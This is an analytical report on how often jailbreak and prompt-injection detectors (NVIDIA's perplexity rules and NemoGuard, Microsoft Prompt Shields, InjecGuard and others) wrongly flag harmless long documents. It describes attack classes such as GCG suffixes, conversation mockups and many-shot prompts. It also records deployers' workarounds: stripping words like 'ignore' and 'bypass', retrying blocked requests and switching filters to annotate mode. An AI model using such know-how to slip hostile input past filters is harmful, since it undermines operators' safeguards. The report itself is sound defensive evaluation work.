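The false positive rate of 7.44% does not reflect this because it is an average over mostly short texts. A 120-character question with a perplexity of 50 would score 2.40, the median for the harmless texts. The rule probably flags nearly all harmless documents of several thousand words.

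### How many of the flags are right

If 1% of inputs are attacks, NVIDIA's figures imply a precision of about 4% for the length rule and 96% for the prefix/suffix rule.

If 100 of 10,000 inputs were attacks, the length rule would catch 31 of them, miss 69, and block 737 harmless texts, about 24 for every attack it caught. This seems like a bad tradeoff for any chatbot, unless a flag only sends the input to a better detector.

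If every attack used GCG, the prefix/suffix rule would catch 98 attacks and block 4 harmless texts. If only one attack in ten used GCG and the rule missed all the rest, its precision would drop to about 71%, and 90% of the attacks would get through. The rule would still be worth having because its FPR is low. A deployer can keep it and effectively switch off the length rule, because the library has a separate threshold for each rule and accepts any positive value.

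### NVIDIA's own caveats

NVIDIA inspected the length rule's false positives by hand and found that some were mislabelled. If these were really jailbreaks, the true FPR on this data is a little below 7.44%, but NVIDIA doesn't say how many there were.

The false positives also included "a substantial number of system-like prompts." A system prompt contains an operator's instructions to a chatbot about what role to play and which rules to follow. Such prompts are often long and fluent, so the formula predicts that the rule will flag them. They are the closest evidence in NVIDIA's data about the shop's FAQ, but the comparison is imperfect because instructions to a chatbot resemble jailbreaks in wording as well as in length.

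NVIDIA concludes that the length rule "should be a generally safe heuristic" for simple question answering and for retrieval-aided generation, where a system looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. The derivation supports this for simple questions. A 20-word question has about 120 characters, so it would be flagged only if its perplexity were below 1.4, which is almost impossible for a normal question.

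NVIDIA is right about retrieval if the rule screens only the user's question. If the application puts the retrieved passages into the same input, three or four passages of 100 words each could be enough to trigger it. People who use a question-answering bot also sometimes paste in a long email and ask what it means, so the rule screens much more text than a simple question.

NVIDIA also warns that both rules will produce significantly more false positives on non-English text and on code. This makes sense for the prefix/suffix rule, since GPT-2 was trained mostly on English and can assign high perplexity to other text. A harmless document that opens with a block of code or ends with a list of web addresses might be flagged for the same reason.

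The warning is more puzzling for the length rule, because a higher perplexity lowers the score. NVIDIA doesn't give a reason. One possible explanation is that GPT-2 splits many non-Latin characters into several tokens, and the rest may be easy to predict after the first. Long runs of spaces in indented code are also predictable. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so both could lower it. A deployer whose users write in Hindi or Russian would have to test the rule on their texts.

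If the server that runs the rules fails, NeMo Guardrails lets every request through and records the failure only in a log. A block rate measured over a period that includes outages will therefore be lower than the rate when the filter is working.

### The perplexity filters of 2023

NVIDIA's *Research on Guardrails* lists *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) as similar to the company's jailbreak filter. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 to compare the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG attacks with that of roughly 175,000 harmless prompts. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, but some harmless prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. These were typically single words or short phrases containing code, mathematics, misspellings or non-English words. Alon and Kamfonas concluded that a filter based on perplexity alone would risk a high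 false positive rate.

They solved this by training a small classifier on both perplexity and length. GCG attacks consist of a whole request plus a long suffix, so a very short text with high perplexity is probably harmless. The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks in the test set, and the published scores imply at most one or two false positives among about 26,000 harmless prompts. It missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people, which had perplexities similar to those of ordinary text.

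NVIDIA's length rule also uses length and perplexity, but in a very different way. Alon and Kamfonas used length to avoid flagging short, harmless prompts with high perplexity, and the 20-word minimum in the prefix/suffix rule does something similar. The length rule instead flags long texts with low perplexity. In Alon and Kamfonas's data, this is where the human-written jailbreaks were mixed in with ordinary prompts, so the rule will catch some of those jailbreaks only by also flagging many harmless prompts.

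In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two filters that flag high perplexity. One scores the whole prompt, and the other cuts it into windows of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and flags the prompt if any window scores too high. Both caught nearly every GCG attack. On harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary chatbot requests, the whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. These rates depended heavily on which chat model computed the perplexity, with the windowed filter's rate ranging from 2.5% to 16.2%.

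Jain and colleagues called the loss of one harmless query in ten "untenable" and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead of discarding them. Their threshold may partly explain the high false positive rates. They set it at the highest perplexity in a set of harmful requests without any attack attached, so the filter flagged any harmless instruction with a higher perplexity than all of those requests.

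AlpacaEval doesn't show what would happen to long documents, but the two filters should treat them differently. One strange product code barely changes a whole-prompt filter's average over a 4,800-word FAQ. The windowed filter would split the FAQ into roughly 640 windows and block it if any one of them exceeded the threshold. If each window independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so, the filter would block the FAQ 47% of the time.

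Choosing the whole-prompt filter for this reason would sacrifice some security. When Jain and colleagues also optimized the attack for low perplexity, the resulting attacks almost always got past the whole-prompt filter but got past the windowed one only about 20% of the time. NVIDIA's prefix/suffix rule is a compromise, since it checks only the two places where a GCG string is most likely to be and leaves most of a long document unchecked.

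Perplexity filters still have the same basic weakness. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. It also warns of false positives on code, web addresses and mathematics, and says a single threshold is unlikely to suit every topic.

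### NVIDIA's embedding-based detector

NVIDIA also offers NemoGuard JailbreakDetect, a trained detector that doesn't use perplexity. An embedding model turns the input into 768 numbers that roughly represent its meaning. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, classifies the input from those numbers.

In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) trained the detector on 80% of about 17,000 prompts and tested it on the remaining 20% and on two public datasets. The last column of the table gives the precision calculated from their results.

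| Test set | FPR | Jailbreaks missed | Precision if 1% of inputs are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakHub | 0.42% | 4.35% | 70% |
| Remaining 20% of the pool | 0.92% | 21.88% | 46% |
| ToxicChat | 0.24% | 81.32% | 44% |

JailbreakHub contains jailbreaks and harmless prompts that people shared on Reddit, Discord and similar sites. The harmless prompts seem hard to classify, because Meta's PromptGuard flagged 51% of them and GPT-3.5 Turbo, asked to act as a detector, flagged 72%. A false positive rate of 0.42% on them would be very good.

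The JailbreakHub result is open to doubt, however, because the detector may have trained on some of the test prompts. JailbreakHub and the largest source of training data both come from the same research group's collection of jailbreaks. It would be odd for a detector to miss 22% of jailbreaks in data held back from its own pool and only 4% in a dataset it had never seen. If all of JailbreakHub's jailbreaks came from the pool, and the detector made no errors on the four-fifths it had trained on, it would miss 22% of the remaining fifth, or about 4.4% overall, almost exactly the published figure. This could be a coincidence, and the same calculation for the FPR gives 0.18%, which doesn't match. Still, 0.92% is probably the safer FPR estimate for a deployer.

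The model card for NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* gives the same error rates on JailbreakHub as the paper but lists different training data, with only one dataset in common. The list may be wrong, or the error rates may have been measured on a different version of the detector from the one NVIDIA distributes.

NVIDIA validated the detector only on English prompts, and neither the card nor the paper reports error rates by length or on FAQs, exam sets, interviews or tutoring logs. The embedding model accepts at most 8,192 tokens. The shop's FAQ, at roughly 6,400 tokens, would fit, but the transcript of a 90-minute interview would not, and the result would then depend on how the software cut it. The detector receives 768 numbers for any document that fits, as many as for a one-line question. For the FAQ, those numbers might mostly reflect its subject, returns and delivery times, and the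 FAQ should then pass. They might also reflect its sixty exchanges between a customer and an assistant, and no published test shows which matters more.

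## Microsoft Prompt Shields and pasted conversations

Prompt Shields is Microsoft's commercial filter against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Microsoft lists a conversation embedded in a single message among the attacks it covers, and a pasted interview looks very much like that. Customers have posted error messages showing that the filter sometimes blocks harmless text. The few available measurements suggest that such false positives are uncommon for emails and probably for short prompts, but nobody seems to have published measurements for interviews, FAQs, exam sets or tutoring logs.

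### What the filter screens

Prompt Shields grew out of an earlier feature called Jailbreak Risk Detection. Zarfati (2024) announced the new name and a second detector in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*. Shao (2024) announced the full release just over five months later in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields GA*.

According to Microsoft, the original detector looks for users' attempts to get around the operator's instructions or the model's safety training. The second looks for instructions that a third party has hidden in a document, email or web page. On Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models, Microsoft checks the last user message and asks developers to mark any documents inside it. If an application doesn't mark the shop's pasted FAQ, the FAQ is part of the user's prompt.

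Each detector returns a yes/no result with no score, so customers can't choose a threshold. The service also has filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, which Microsoft says rate a text at one of four severity levels. Azure reports these results separately from the jailbreak result, so a full error message shows which filter blocked a text.

### The conversation-mockup class

Microsoft lists four classes of user-prompt attack: attempts to change the system's rules, role-play, encoded text, and "Embedding a conversation mockup to confuse the model". In the last of these, a user puts invented turns of conversation into a single query to make the assistant disregard its rules.

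Microsoft's definition covers only text that puts conversational turns into a single message in order to make the chatbot drop its rules. A pasted interview and the shop's FAQ both contain such turns, but nobody in them is telling the chatbot to drop its rules. A tutoring log may contain instructions such as "forget the formula and draw a diagram", but the tutor is addressing the student. None of these documents is an attack under the definition. A harder case would be the transcript of a security course in which the trainer reads a jailbreak aloud.

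However, a trained classifier doesn't apply the definition. It can more easily learn to detect the turns than the purpose behind them, which an attacker may never state. A many-shot attack doesn't need a line telling the model to disregard its rules, because it shows an invented assistant complying again and again. To catch such an attack, a classifier has to react to the harmful answers, the run of turns, or both.

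*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), a paper with several Microsoft authors, describes the training data for Prompt Shields as proprietary, so outsiders can't check how far the filter relies on conversation turns. The paper covers a public contest to trick a simulated email assistant, with Prompt Shields as one of the defences. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that real emails usually contain instructions, and that text classifiers may not distinguish these from attacks with the same surface features.

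### What deployers have reported

When Azure blocks a prompt, the main error message refers only to a "content management policy". The filter category that triggered the block appears in a more detailed part of the error, which some deployers leave out of their posts.

Three posts do include it. In each, the jailbreak flag fired and all four harm categories came back as "safe".

In the first case, callers spelled their names to a voice agent that used GPT-5.4. In the undated thread *LiveKit Support for Transcript Normalization Before LLM Calls*, sahil.dutta reports that Azure rejected transcripts containing text such as "S A H I L". This text looks a little like Microsoft's class of encoding attacks, which includes character transformations, and not like a conversation mockup. The class is a guess, since the error doesn't name one.

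In *Azure OpenAI API* (7 April 2025), Gavranović described a scheduling assistant. The user set up automatic daily reports, disabled them, and then asked for them again, this time on the tenth of each month. The last request sometimes worked and sometimes triggered the jailbreak flag. A moderator on Microsoft's forum replied that detection is probabilistic and that commands like "enable X" and "disable Y" can resemble jailbreak patterns.

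The moderator offered no evidence for this, and a classifier normally gives the same text the same score. It seems at least as likely that the text changed. Gavranović's application added system prompts and other context that the post doesn't show, and its main model ran at a temperature of 0.5, at which replies vary between runs. If any of that varying text reached the filter, an input near the threshold could pass once and fail the next time.

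The third post, *Avoiding jailbreak flag at a Generation flag in RAG*, includes a log entry from 7 May 2025. The application had sent a question in Polish about capital ties between borrowers, together with procedures it had retrieved. The error came on the fifth attempt, so retrying apparently didn't help. The cause may be that Polish is not one of the eight languages in which Microsoft trained and tested Prompt Shields. The retrieved procedures may have triggered the filter instead, but the post doesn't include them.

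Three other accounts leave it unclear which filter category was triggered. The one closest to an interview transcript is an undated forum thread, *How to bypass Azure OpenAI content filtering or clean transcripts before processing*. In it, a developer who scores interviews conducted by a voice bot reports that Azure blocks roughly half of the requests, with no clear pattern. The developer blames garbled speech recognition but adds that some transcripts did contain problematic words. Another participant suggests that poor audio creates accidental profanity. If so, a harm category probably blocked the requests, and the interview format was not the cause. Garbled words might also trigger the jailbreak flag, as spelled-out names did. The thread does not include a full error message, which would have helped settle the question.

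In *How to fix innocuous prompts being flagged as jailbreaks?* (3 December 2024), Suard reports that two questions about a product catalogue were flagged as jailbreaks, but doesn't include the error. One of the questions asked for flow control valves rated at 3,000 psi. The prompts were still blocked after Suard set the jailbreak filter to "off", so either the setting hadn't taken effect or a different filter was blocking them.

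The last of the three comes from *Default prompt flagged with content violation*, an undated bug report for the website software Drupal. In it, jonas139 found that Azure blocked the default translation prompt, which told the model to treat any later attempt to trick it as a prompt injection. The translation worked once jonas139 removed that instruction. The error doesn't specify a category, but the instruction contains nothing violent, sexual or hateful, so the most likely explanation is that the jailbreak detector misclassified it as an attack.

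Complaints about harmful-content filters can look similar but have a different cause. In *How do teams handle Azure OpenAI content filters for contextual sensitive content* (23 January 2026), B.B described a tool that summarises meetings between support workers and their clients, including victims of crime. Azure blocked summaries when the transcripts mentioned abuse, assault or self-harm, even though B.B had set the filters to the lowest available level. B.B attributes the blocks to the subject matter of these long transcripts, so changing the speaker labels would presumably make no difference. A December 2025 thread, *Handling Content Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case*, raises a similar problem with the self-harm filter and medical notes.

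These accounts show that Prompt Shields blocks harmless text, sometimes for reasons the deployer can't work out, but none shows that it blocked a transcript because it was divided into conversational turns. They also can't show how often harmless text is blocked, because people rarely post on a forum about transcripts that went through. The figure of one half comes from a single application, with no count of requests and no indication of which filter was involved.

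### The available error rates

Microsoft doesn't appear to publish a false positive rate for Prompt Shields. It warns in its *Prompt Shields* documentation that the filter "may flag legitimate prompts", and says in a blog post that the filter's "contextual awareness" reduces false positives.

Microsoft may have trouble measuring the false positive rate in production, because privacy rules and contracts often prevent a provider's staff from reading the texts that a filter has judged (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman 2026, *CorrectGuard*). The three Microsoft researchers tested whether another model could estimate if a filter's decisions were right. For one open filter, GPT-5.4 was correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% for assuming that every decision was right. That filter missed 59% of attacks and flagged only 10% of harmless texts, so the result mostly reflects how well GPT-5.4 detected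 missed attacks. The researchers didn't test Prompt Shields.

The best published figure comes from the email contest, for which Abdelnabi and colleagues ran Prompt Shields on 1,000 real Enron emails. It flagged none of them, so the true FPR on similar emails is probably below 0.3%. This is fairly good evidence that Prompt Shields rarely flags pasted conversations, because the emails included forwarded threads, inline replies and quoted text. Like a pasted conversation, a forwarded thread contains several people's turns, but it usually lacks labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" and rarely has sixty question-and-answer pairs.

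There are two other reasons for caution. The researchers calibrated the threshold themselves, aiming for an FPR below 5% on their calibration texts, whereas customers get the threshold Microsoft has chosen. The classifier also missed many attacks, and a detector that flags only the clearest attacks will have few false positives. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the attacks that had triggered the assistant's email tool, two versions of the classifier caught 60% and 68% of those from the contest's first phase, and 43% and 49% of those from the second. They used a threshold of 0.99, at which neither version flagged any of their synthetic harmless emails.

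A less reliable source gives similar results. *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*, a leaderboard on which the security company GuardionAI ranks its own product first, lists an FPR of 2.4%, a recall of 27.9% and a precision of 93.5% for Prompt Shields. These figures imply that more than half of the test inputs were attacks. If 1% were attacks, the same FPR and recall would give a precision of about 11%.

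Long documents may have a higher false positive rate than this. Prompt Shields accepts at most 10,000 characters per request. TrueFoundry, whose gateway connects applications to AI services, splits longer texts and blocks the whole request if any piece is flagged. The shop's 28,800-character FAQ would need at least three pieces. If each had an independent 2.4% chance of being falsely flagged, the FAQ would have a 7% chance of being blocked.

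Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters of three large cloud platforms in early 2025 but doesn't name them, so its results can't be tied to Microsoft. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells competing products. With every filter at its strictest setting, the platforms blocked 0.1%, 0.6% and 13.1% of 1,000 harmless prompts. On the strictest platform, 95 of the 131 blocked prompts were mathematics questions. This suggests that a maths exam pasted in by a teacher could be blocked, although Unit 42 tested single questions and had also switched on the harmful-content filters.

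Low average false positive rates don't contradict the deployers' complaints, because a filter that rarely errs overall may still flag most callers who spell out their names.

### What deployers can change

Microsoft's first suggestion for false positives is to switch the filter from "block" to "annotate", which reports an attack but lets the request through and leaves the response to the application's code. *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, an individual's guide for insurers, recommends this mode. It removes all blocks, but it offers no protection unless somebody has written code that acts on the flag. Going without that protection may be acceptable for a tool that only summarises interviews, but an agent that can send email or change customer records needs some other safeguard.

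Annotation also lets a deployer measure the false positive rate on its own documents, which no published source can supply. A company could run 300 past interviews through the filter and have someone read the flagged ones. If the filter flagged none, the true false positive rate on similar interviews would probably be below 1%. Microsoft also advises deployers to review which attack subtypes cause the false positives, but this is hard because the example response in its documentation contains only the "detected" and "filtered" values, not the subtype.

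Turning the shield off lets harmless documents through, as annotation does, but leaves no record of what the filter would have flagged. One participant in the interview-scoring thread says that nobody can disable Azure's filtering. This seems wrong for the jailbreak detector, which Microsoft describes as optional. The moderator who answered B.B says that only approved customers get full control over filtering for the harm categories.

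A developer can also mark pasted material as a document, to show that it is something to read and not the user's request. The developer can use delimiters in the prompt or, in direct requests to Prompt Shields, a separate field. But Microsoft's list for documents also includes the conversation-mockup class, so an interview could still be flagged. The list has six further classes, including commands to delete, modify or access data, and an FAQ that tells customers how to delete their accounts might resemble one of these. Microsoft suggests exempting trusted sources from document scanning, which would solve the problem for the shop's own FAQ if nobody has tampered with the source page.

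Spotlighting works on the main model, not the detector. It marks untrusted text so that the model is less likely to follow instructions inside it. Microsoft's version, still in preview and off by default, converts documents to base-64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Microsoft reports that in experiments with GPT models, spotlighting cut the success rate of indirect injection from over 50% to below 2% without harming task performance.

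Spotlighting can't stop Prompt Shields from flagging an interview, but it could give the model some protection in annotate mode, where the filter no longer blocks anything. That protection is far from complete. On the fourth level of the email contest, where the attacker had to extract a figure from another email, 53% of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini defended by spotlighting eventually succeeded, compared with 60% for the text classifier. Spotlighting also makes documents longer, because base-64 uses four characters for every three bytes. The shop's 28,800-character FAQ would grow to about 38,400 characters, and Microsoft warns that large documents may exceed the input limit. The model also occasionally mentions the encoding in its answer, which would puzzle the support manager.

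Finally, deployers can clean a transcript before sending it. In the LiveKit thread, another participant supplied a few lines of code that join three or more single letters separated by spaces, so that "S A H I L" becomes "SAHIL". This takes little work and leaves the filter on, though nobody in the thread reports whether it worked. The same code would damage a tutoring log by joining a student's multiple-choice answers, "A C B D", into one word.

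Broader cleaning is riskier. The moderator who answered Gavranović suggested deleting words such as "ignore", "bypass" and "override" from earlier messages. The sample code removes these strings even inside longer words, so a job candidate's statement "I ignored the alarm" would become "I d the alarm". Participants in the interview-scoring thread recommend spell-checking and discarding passages that the speech recogniser was unsure of. Both could change a candidate's score, and discarding passages would probably hurt people with strong accents or poor microphones most. As with removing role tags, these changes let the request through and lower the deployer's block rate, but the model then evaluates a different text.

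The moderator also suggested retrying blocked requests. This takes little effort if the blocks are intermittent, but an application that retries automatically also gives attackers extra chances to get past the filter.

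## Test sets of harmless text that resembles attacks

Ordinary harmless prompts are a weak test of over-defence because few look like attacks. Several groups of researchers have therefore written harmless text that resembles attacks. On the best-known of these test sets, three detectors flagged more than nine in ten harmless prompts. However, most of the sets test how detectors respond to suspicious words, and very few test how they respond to format. None of them gives a false positive rate for FAQs, exam sets, interview transcripts or tutoring logs.

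### NotInject

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words that are common in prompt injections. To find these words, Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, then picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant candidates. Three people with security expertise then rated how often each remaining word appears in attacks, and Li and Liu kept those with an average rating above 3 out of 5.

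GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. It checked them for anything resembling an injection, and people then reviewed them.

Li and Liu ran the prompts through several detectors and two general-purpose filters. The last column of the table averages the results on two separate sets of attacks.

| Detector | FPR on NotInject | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
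| PromptGuard (Meta) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, asked to act as a detector | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard (Li and Liu's own) | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (content classifier) | 0.3% | 28.3% |

PromptGuard was hardly better than a rule that flags everything when tested on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. When a programmer asked whether to ignore a warning, ProtectAI v2 gave extremely high weight to the word "ignore" and flagged the question as an attack.

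Li and Liu describe an accuracy below 60% on NotInject as close to random guessing. This is a little misleading, because every prompt in the set is harmless and a detector that never flags anything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 scores close to 100%, but it also misses most of the attacks it is tested on.

More trigger words generally meant more false positives. ProtectAI v2 flagged 24% of the prompts with one trigger, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three. Part of the increase may come from the subject matter, since 41 of the three-trigger prompts are technical, compared with 16 of the one-trigger prompts.

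Like the OR-Bench prompts, these are short requests with suspicious wording, so they can't show how a detector handles sixty exchanges in a row. They still matter for the shop's FAQ because Li and Liu found that detectors react to "cancel", among other words, and an FAQ about orders will use it repeatedly. It is unknown whether a few such words would be enough to get a 4,800-word document flagged.

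### How Li and Liu retrained their detector

Li and Liu first trained InjecGuard, a classifier built on DeBERTa, on public datasets. They found that some formats common in attacks, such as CSV files, were rare in the data, so they used GPT-4o-mini to write 435 more attacks in 17 formats, including chat conversations, HTML, Markdown and tables.

Adding these attacks, which made up only about 0.6% of the training data, raised the FPR on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%. The detector also caught 76.0% of attacks, up from 70.2%, and made slightly fewer errors on ordinary harmless text. Li and Liu describe no harmless texts written to match the new attacks, whereas Ji and colleagues generated paired examples for this purpose. NotInject has no prompts formatted as chats or tables, so it can't measure whether the detector also became more likely to flag text just for being in those formats.

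To reduce the false positives, Li and Liu used a method called Mitigating Over-defense for Free. They fed the trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flags reveals a bias. They then used GPT-4o-mini to generate 1,000 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the flagged tokens, though an appendix lists only 762. Finally, they added the sentences to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch.

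The FPR on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while detection of attacks rose slightly, to 77.4%. Fine-tuning the existing detector on the new sentences worked much less well and left the FPR at 31.9%. The number of sentences also mattered:

| Harmless sentences added | FPR on NotInject | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

The method needs no over-defence dataset, but its success on NotInject is less impressive than it looks because the same model wrote the training sentences and the test prompts, from the same instructions, with the same one, two or three suspicious words in each. The finished detector still flagged 23.9% of harmless prompts from another benchmark, WildGuard.

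The method is also poorly suited to finding a bias towards form, because its vocabulary could include a speaker label such as "Assistant" but not a run of sixty questions and answers. A similar check for form would be to run the detector on harmless texts in many layouts and record which layouts it flags.

Li, Liu and two colleagues later renamed the detector PIGuard. They trained it with a limit of 512 tokens, so the shop's FAQ, at about 6,400 tokens, would have to be split into at least 13 pieces.

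### Content classifiers on the same prompts

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran NotInject on eight classifiers that detect harmful content. Their results show how much of the false-positive problem is specific to injection detectors.

| Classifier | FPR, one trigger | FPR, two triggers | FPR, three triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
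| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even Granite's 10.62% is well below the 18.6% of the same three-trigger prompts that InjecGuard flagged. This is roughly as expected, because the word "ignore" is unlikely to trigger a content classifier. Each prompt is 0.88% of its group, so most of the differences between the other classifiers come from a handful of prompts.

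LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own classifier. Most guard models read a text and predict a one-word verdict. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words and estimates how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It picks the label that gives the better reconstruction. This is meant to base the decision on the whole text, which should make it harder for one suspicious phrase to dominate.

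That may help, but ShieldGemma also had no false positives and uses the usual method. LLaDA-Guard still flagged 12.1% of PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. Lek and colleagues also don't report how many prompt injections LLaDA-Guard catches, so its 0% result is no reason to replace an injection detector with it.

### Trigger words in context

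Words like "ignore" usually appear in the middle of a longer request. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) wrote test prompts for six imagined assistants that answer questions about shopping, travel, films, shares, Covid and Python programming. GPT-4o built the harmless prompts from a normal question, a linking phrase containing a trigger word from NotInject, and a harmless follow-up. In one example, a user asks how Python functions work, continues with "Also, once that's obeyed", and requests a demonstration.

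Few people write like that, so the prompts are less natural than their subjects suggest. They still show how much the subject affects the false positive rate. ProtectAI v2 flagged 27% of the harmless Python prompts, 43% of those about films and 82% of those about travel. Its average for NotInject was 43%, so a travel company that relied on that figure would underestimate its false positive rate by almost half.

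The evaluation's results for InjecGuard and Fmops look like errors and should carry little weight. In five of the six subjects, InjecGuard apparently flagged at least 98% of harmless prompts and missed at least 98% of attacks. Reversing its answers would make it at least 98% accurate on both, which suggests that the evaluation swapped its labels. Fmops apparently flagged nothing, although Li and Liu found that it flagged 94% of NotInject.

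GPT-4o had a false positive rate of 3% to 13% and missed 7% to 16% of attacks. It also wrote the prompts, which Kholkar and Ahuja acknowledge may have given it an advantage.

They then trained three detectors of their own, one each for Python, films and shares, on prompts generated in the same way. These had an FPR of at most 2.05% and missed almost no attacks. On NotInject, however, their detector CaptureGuard had an FPR of 21%, compared with 12.7% for InjecGuard, even though CaptureGuard's training prompts used NotInject's trigger words. The low error rates seem to depend partly on training and testing on the same kind of sentence.

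### Testing form directly

*SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of form. Its detector, also called SelfGuard, learns from harmless image-text pairs and altered copies of them. Some alterations insert a template that imitates the way attackers disguise a request. Because every input pairs an image with text, the results may not carry over to a pasted document.

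Jing and colleagues made three variants of each of 218 harmless image-and-question pairs. One variant added instructions to play a role or follow a particular style, as attackers also do. Another added alarming words, and the third loosened the connection between image and text.

| Detector | FPR, role-play | FPR, alarming words | FPR, image and text mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 6.9% | 18.4% | 3.7% |
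| HiddenDetect, larger version | 8.7% | 54.1% | 4.6% |
| HiddenDetect, smaller version | 11.5% | 44.5% | 5.1% |
| JailDAM | 34.0% | 81.7% | 30.3% |

SelfGuard did much better than JailDAM, which compares inputs with a stored list of unsafe concepts. On role-play, SelfGuard had 15 false positives and the larger HiddenDetect had 19, a difference that could easily be chance. For every detector, alarming words caused more false positives than role-play did. This is mildly reassuring for people whose documents have ordinary content in a suspicious format, though an instruction to answer as a pirate is a much weaker format signature than sixty labelled exchanges.

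A second test used templates, longer questions and questions that need several steps of reasoning. SelfGuard flagged 20.18% of these harmless inputs and JailDAM 34.86%. Jing and colleagues don't report separate results for the three kinds, so the effect of length alone is unknown. SelfGuard caught 99.08% of the attacks in this test, but if only 1% of inputs were attacks, fewer than 5% of the inputs it flagged would be attacks.

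Jing and colleagues' most informative test of whether detectors react to format uses attacks that present a harmful request as text inside an image. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. When the harmless inputs were ordinary pictures with questions, JailDAM scored 0.83 and the smaller HiddenDetect 0.81. When they were harmless XSTest prompts turned into the same kind of text image as the attacks, JailDAM fell to 0.54 and HiddenDetect to 0.17, which means HiddenDetect usually gave the harmless input a higher score than the attack. SelfGuard stayed at 0.998.

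The two weaker detectors seem to have mostly learned to recognise pictures of text. Wording may also explain some of the drop, because XSTest prompts sound dangerous.

### Estimating precision at a low false-positive rate

None of these test sets measures the precision a filter would have in deployment, because their harmless prompts are deliberately difficult. Estimating that precision requires the filter's true and false positive rates on more ordinary text, at a threshold that would be tolerable in practice.

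Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) compared injection detectors at a fixed false positive rate of 0.1% in *PromptShield*. Their own detector caught 65.3% of attacks, and PromptGuard, the best of the earlier ones, caught 9.4%. If 1% of inputs were attacks, about 87% of the inputs PromptShield flagged would be attacks, compared with about 49% for PromptGuard. PromptGuard's 97% detection rate in Li and Liu's tests therefore comes with more false positives than most deployers could accept.

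Small changes in the threshold can have large effects. In one of Jing and colleagues' tests, raising SelfGuard's threshold from 0.45 to 0.50 cut the false positives from about 12 to 2, based on the published precision and recall, but also cut the share of attacks caught from 92% to 69%.

A high AUROC does not guarantee good results at a low FPR, because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that examine the internal activity of the main model. One of them, MTK, had an AUROC of 0.918 on a type of attack that adds a suffix to the request, but it caught only 0.2% of those attacks when the threshold was set for an FPR of 5%. At a target FPR of 1%, the best of the four detectors caught an average of 41.6% of attacks across twelve types. If one input in 100 were an attack, its precision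 would be only about 30%.

The deployer must also choose the threshold before the test, on separate data that resembles the real traffic. Choosing it on the test set would make the FPR look better than it is. Tehabsim and colleagues first aimed for an FPR of 5% by setting thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, the collection of tidy instructions that NVIDIA also used. On real users' prompts from ToxicChat, MTK's FPR was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the main model, and the FPR of a windowed perplexity filter, which judges only the text, was 12.2% to 17.4%.

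When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold using equally small samples of real users' prompts instead of Dolly prompts, the FPR fell to close to 5%, so the small number of Dolly prompts was not the main reason for the high FPR. The higher threshold also let more attacks through. With Llama-2 as the main model, the average share of attacks that MTK caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% figure depended on a threshold that would have blocked almost a quarter of ToxicChat's harmless prompts.

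Real users' prompts still differ from a company's documents, so a threshold set on short questions from the public could fail on a firm's interview transcripts the way the Dolly threshold failed on ToxicChat.

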